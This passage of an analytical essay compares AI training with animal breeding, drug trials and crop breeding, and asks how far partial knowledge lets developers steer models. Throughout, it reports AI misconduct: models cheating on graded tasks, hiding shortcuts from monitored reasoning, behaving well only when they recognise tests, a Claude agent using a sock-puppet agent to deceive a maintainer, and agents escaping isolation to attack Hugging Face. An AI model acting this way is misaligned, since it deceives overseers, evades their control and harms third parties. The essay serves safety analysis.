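| Meat chickens | How recorded traits run in families | Weight, later more than forty traits | Years | Partly | Bad legs, failing hearts, lost control of appetite |
| Texas maize | Its cytoplasm made detasselling unnecessary | Disease and harvests in American fields | At least one growing season | Only for later crops | Sensitivity to the toxin of a new fungal strain |
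| Lithium | Roughly which blood levels help and which poison | The level in the blood | Days | Usually, if doctors act early | The mechanism, which is still unclear |
| Heart drugs in CAST | The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats | Extra heartbeats, then deaths | Nearly two years | Not for those who died | The drugs' own fatal effects |
| TGN1412 | Its effect in animals | Volunteers' symptoms | Longer than the gap between doses | Not fully | Human immune cells that reacted violently |
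| Fine-tuning on insecure code | The narrow task in the data | Coding, then answers on other subjects | One training run | Yes, from a saved copy | Malice on other subjects, and cues that revive it |
| Claude's character | A rough idea of where the fault came from | Honeypots and a broader assessment | One training run | Before release | Misbehaviour far from the training situations |

Partial knowledge was enough when people measured the outcome they cared about, or something closely tied to it, knew which way to correct it, and could correct it before an error caused lasting damage. A correction has to be fast compared with the growth of the damage, so speed alone does not explain the results. The X-15 broke up even though its controller adjusted itself continuously. Chicken breeders took decades, but they could keep trying after producing lame birds, and they repaired much of the harm.

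Feedback fails when the measurement looks good while the outcome gets worse. Extra heartbeats became rarer even as patients died, and maize harvests stayed healthy until race T arrived. Measuring the same things more often would not have revealed either problem.

In most of the failures, taking one more fact into account would have been enough to prevent the harm, which seems to count against the need for a complete model. But the fact was different each time, and people identified it only afterwards or ignored it beforehand. The best answer is a precaution that works without knowing the fact, such as planting crops with several kinds of cytoplasm, assigning patients at random, or waiting a day between volunteers. These precautions worked, or would have worked, on systems that could not notice them and change their behaviour in response.

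### Breeding as a model of training

People who expect training to fail often compare it with natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, argue that natural selection favoured human ancestors only for leaving descendants. It gave them a desire for sex, which reliably led to children until people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a network trained for a high score will similarly acquire desires that match the score in training but diverge from it once the network has more options.

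Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this a weak analogy because trainers can deliberately shape what a network learns. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings, thought animal breeding was a better comparison and that it led to a "much more tentative conclusion". He wrote that if humans had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities.

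So Christiano did expect an eventual breakdown, and the breeders in his example selected for the trait they wanted. Chicken breeders first selected for weight. When they added leg health to the score, leg health improved for 25 years, which supports his view of what breeders can do once they measure the right trait.

Duncan Sabien of MIRI endorses Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and thinks current systems are showing the deception, hacking and unreliable proxies that MIRI predicted. Writing for himself rather than the institute, he responded to the breeding analogy with the example of a tiger's coat. Deer are poor at telling orange from green, so natural selection hid tigers from deer but left them bright orange to human eyes. Selection acts only on what the selector can detect, and other features can change unnoticed. AI developers also lack the familiar starting point that dog breeders have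 in an existing animal. Even with that advantage, breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs with breathing problems.

The broiler's appetite and the maize plant's sensitivity to a toxin fit this argument well. But features that nobody selects still vary within limits, and a little knowledge of the prior can rule out many results. For example, mammals' hair pigments range only from black to reddish yellow, so someone who knew this could have predicted that a camouflaged tiger would not be green.

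One of MIRI's critics made a similar point about neural networks, which are biased towards simple functions and so are very unlikely to learn most of the functions that fit their training data. The critic thought the real difficulty was that nobody knows which training data would produce the behaviour people want. Another member of MIRI's staff asked why the simplest function that fits should be safe, though the critic had not claimed that it would be. To the critic, today's language models seemed fairly safe because they approximate human text, which people can read. That reason would no longer apply once AI systems trained other AI systems on text they had generated too fast for anyone to check.

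The critic is right that counting the functions that fit proves little. But a bias towards simplicity helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one, and in the experiment with coloured digits it was not. The underlying disagreement is about how predictable training is. If training follows regular laws, developers can learn them by experimenting on smaller or earlier models, but they will learn much less this way if small accidents decide the result. The evidence is mixed. A simple theory predicted when the digit networks would switch from using colour to using shape, but agents that differed only in their random seeds learned to seek different targets in a maze.

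Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two results that show how hard it still is to predict what a model will learn from its training. Training on insecure code made a model malicious in general, and training on nineteenth-century names for birds made one express nineteenth-century opinions about women. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed exercises they could find, but the damage did not spread in the same way. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

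The rule "cheat when there is a grader" fits such exercises as well as "cheat" does, so the result is understandable in hindsight. To predict it, the researchers would have needed to know which of these rules the model was likely to learn.

### How precisely each method can steer

Training with written examples is much more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can then only keep or reject the whole animal. Choosing one bird in seven provides about 2.8 bits (log₂ 7) per bird kept. A written answer of 500 word fragments gives gradient descent 500 targets, and the correction can adjust every parameter. A network can also represent an idea such as "what people would want", which a dog's genes do not contain.

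Some defenders of training conclude that it should produce better results than dog breeding, which turned wolves into animals that rarely attack people unprovoked. This is only partly convincing, because a network can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. The behavior of dogs is also reassuring only at their current level of ability, since a vastly more intelligent dog might prefer to replace its owner with one who played with it all day.

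The advantage in precision shrinks in reinforcement learning. A single score for a long piece of work is more like a breeder's decision to keep or reject a bird, and a solution that cheats may score as high as an honest one.

Trainers can also act against faults that natural selection could not reach. Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives the example of ice cream, which did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so natural selection could not remove a taste for it. Trainers can penalize unwanted behaviour directly, but they first have to produce a situation in which it appears. Developers can give a model a fictional chance to blackmail someone. A chance to take over the world is much harder to stage, and a capable model might not believe it.

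### What parents know about children

Raising children may be weaker evidence than it seems that people can instil values without a complete model of the learner. One writer on alignment credited parents' success to a good understanding of children's inductive biases. A sceptic replied that most values pass on without it, because children imitate adults who are not paying attention to them, and share their parents' genes and often much of their surroundings. The sceptic guessed, without data, that about 35% of children would love playing the piano if their parents set out to make them love it, compared with 3% otherwise. If so, deliberate teaching works but often fails.

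A defender of the original claim answered that parents' understanding is practical. A father who sees his son scowl while agreeing to clean his room can predict that the boy will do it today for a snack, but not later without one. He can predict this without reading his son's brain because he knows enough about children to distrust good behaviour under supervision. Developers need to make the same judgement about a model that passes its tests.

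The sceptic has the stronger case about ordinary families, and the defender conceded that deliberate parenting is probably not the main cause of their success. The father also has the advantage of having been a child. A network trained on human writing picks up many human ideas, but it lacks the shared biology that makes a child's reactions familiar. However, developers can choose the network's rewards, while parents have to work with those a child's brain provides.

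### Christiano's warning

By November 2026, Christiano was warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in the three lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He thinks the chance would be about even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes it is much lower in practice, but still considers it exceptionally high.

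In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He has no quantitative model behind these estimates and calls any figure a subjective opinion.

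His argument begins with how developers train models. They reward high scores, so models learn to pursue them, sometimes by cheating. Penalties can teach a model to cheat more cleverly. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model learned to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning. A model that treats rules as obstacles may come to treat the people who enforce them the same way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of his examples, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

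Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research, leaving less time to correct such faults. Infobae reports that he had recently raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds. His evidence included a test made up of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours. AI systems now completed around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

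This warning is compatible with his breeding analogy. Even in 2022 he thought that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. In the analogy, breeders selected for friendliness and were supervised throughout by the most capable friendly people. Developers now reward success at tasks, much as early chicken breeders selected for weight, and rapid automated research could move too fast for careful supervisors to keep up. He also expected training to continue as intelligence gradually increased, but that safeguard is weaker if many stages of progress pass within a few months.

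The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes the warning seriously but lists reasons a model that had seized control of its own grading might stop there. It might have no goal beyond its reward, or it might rate going further as too risky. People might also notice in time. These possibilities are hard to dismiss. The incidents so far are good evidence that pursuing a score can lead agents to deceive people and break into systems, but weaker evidence about whether they would go on to seize lasting power.

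Developers have also made progress against cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, and models from several other companies exceeded 10%. A low rate can still produce many failures in an agent that works all day. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% risk, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 opportunities would be

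1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

A developer may be able to catch and repair these failures in routine work, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

### Models that recognize a test

A chicken's growth doesn't depend on whether it expects to be weighed, but language models can recognize an evaluation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

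Suppose an untrustworthy model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations, but never when it recognizes a test. A trustworthy model never misbehaves. If the untrustworthy model recognizes a proportion q of the tests, each test without misbehaviour multiplies the odds in favour of "trustworthy" by

1 / (1 − 0.1(1 − q)).

| Share of tests the untrustworthy model recognizes | Increase in the odds after 100 tests without misbehaviour |
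|---|---|
| 0% | about 38,000-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold |
| 99% | 1.1-fold |
| 100% | none |

At 100%, more tests are as uninformative as more red squares. In a 2022 post, Christiano accepts the underlying problem that a sufficiently capable model could perform well in training for many different motives, because good performance helps it preserve its influence.

A model that can't tell a test from real use has a reason to behave well in both, whatever its motives. Developers can check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Test results also don't always overstate how well a model behaves, since OpenAI found some models more careful in real use than in comparable tests. Christiano argued in 2022 that training on impressive tasks selects against models that hide their abilities. This is a good reason to expect developers to see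 new skills before those skills become extremely dangerous, but seeing a skill doesn't show what a model would use it for.

An AI model that understands why people are testing it may change its behaviour to satisfy them, and this difference weakens the analogy with the older cases most. Lithium levels and chickens' legs can be hard to measure accurately, but neither changes to suit the person measuring it. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about such a model.

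### Testers who fall behind

Breeders remained more intelligent than their chickens, but people may not remain more intelligent than the AI systems they supervise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, according to Field. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to check AI.

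Testers can check a system's results without fully understanding the system. Counting deaths in the CAST trial did not require knowing how the drugs caused them. Christiano argued in 2022 that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. His claim is most convincing when there is a definite test of the result, as with a proof that a computer can verify. It is less convincing for a research plan whose harmful effects might appear years later, or for a program that could contain a hidden, deliberate flaw.

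Developers could use a trusted model to help supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that model to supervise the next. This resembles the friendly breeders in Christiano's thought experiment. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving the intended values, and later models never repair a failure, the chance that the values survive ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repairs would raise that chance, but they would be harder if a fault also stopped the supervising model from reporting faults. Robust control can't readily be applied to this problem because nobody has a justified bound on how much a model's values might change at each step.

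Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve. That might work, but people would then depend on the systems whose reliability they are trying to establish.

### Many copies of one flaw

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, about ten would have it, and the other 990 might contain the damage. If all the agents were instead copies of one model with a 1% chance of the fault, there would be a 99% chance that none had it and a 1% chance that all did. The expected number of faulty agents is ten in both cases, but only the shared fault could plausibly affect every agent at once. Texas cytoplasm exposed the American maize crop to a similar risk.

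Unlike maize plants, AI agents can also coordinate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Christiano and Wiblin say the agents took over the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode resembled an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to seize power more widely.

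About 500 agents did not take part, so a common origin does not guarantee common behaviour. The instructions and information an agent receives also affect what it does. Identical copies make some faults easier to handle, because a problem found in one copy may also exist in the others, and a successful correction can be applied to every copy. In a drug trial, by contrast, a harmful reaction in one patient may not occur in another.

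Diversity, the maize breeders' best precaution, carries over only partly to AI. A developer can use a different model to monitor the agents, but models trained on similar text with similar methods may share weaknesses. Using several models reduces the risk only to the extent that their faults are independent, and developers have to test whether they are.

### What trainers can do that breeders could not

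Trainers can choose the examples a network learns from, add cases that distinguish two rules, and remove cases that reward the wrong one. No breeder has this much control over what an animal learns. But nobody reads every document in a large pretraining dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces many of its own examples, and a badly designed task can reward behavior its designers didn't expect. Control over the data is most useful when trainers know which mistakes to look for.

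AI developers can also return to a saved copy of a model and train it again with one change. Chicken breeders could not return to 1957 and select for healthy legs from the start, so they had to breed better legs into the birds they had. Developers can repeat training runs to check whether a result came from a change in the data or from the random seed. Experiments on small models cost less, although a larger model may respond differently.

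Repeating training runs until a model passes a test can still leave a large chance that the model is bad, if most runs produce bad models. Suppose the test rejects 90% of bad models and accepts every good one. If one run in ten produces a bad model, only about 1% of the models that pass are bad. If nine runs in ten do, about 47% are. Developers therefore need at least a rough bound on how often training goes wrong, but they don't need a description of every way it can happen.

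People also can't start again if a failure removes their control. In a 2022 post, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from earlier failures. Staged drug trials also rely on learning from early failures, though the TGN1412 trial showed that even the first small exposure can do serious harm. A model might also pass every limited trial and then fail when it first has enough access to act without people's permission.

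Finally, developers can inspect a network's parameters and activity in far more detail than a breeder can inspect a living brain. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) describes a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that uses this access during training. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematical puzzles and were told not to open an available file of answers. Ordinary training taught them to open the file almost every time. Goodfire used a probe, a small model that detects a concept in another network's activity, to penalize signs of cheating. The company reports that this sharply reduced the models' tendency to cheat.

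Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A larger model might represent cheating more clearly, as the company expects, or training might teach it to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Developers could check for this by keeping a second probe out of training and by counting directly how often the model opens the file.
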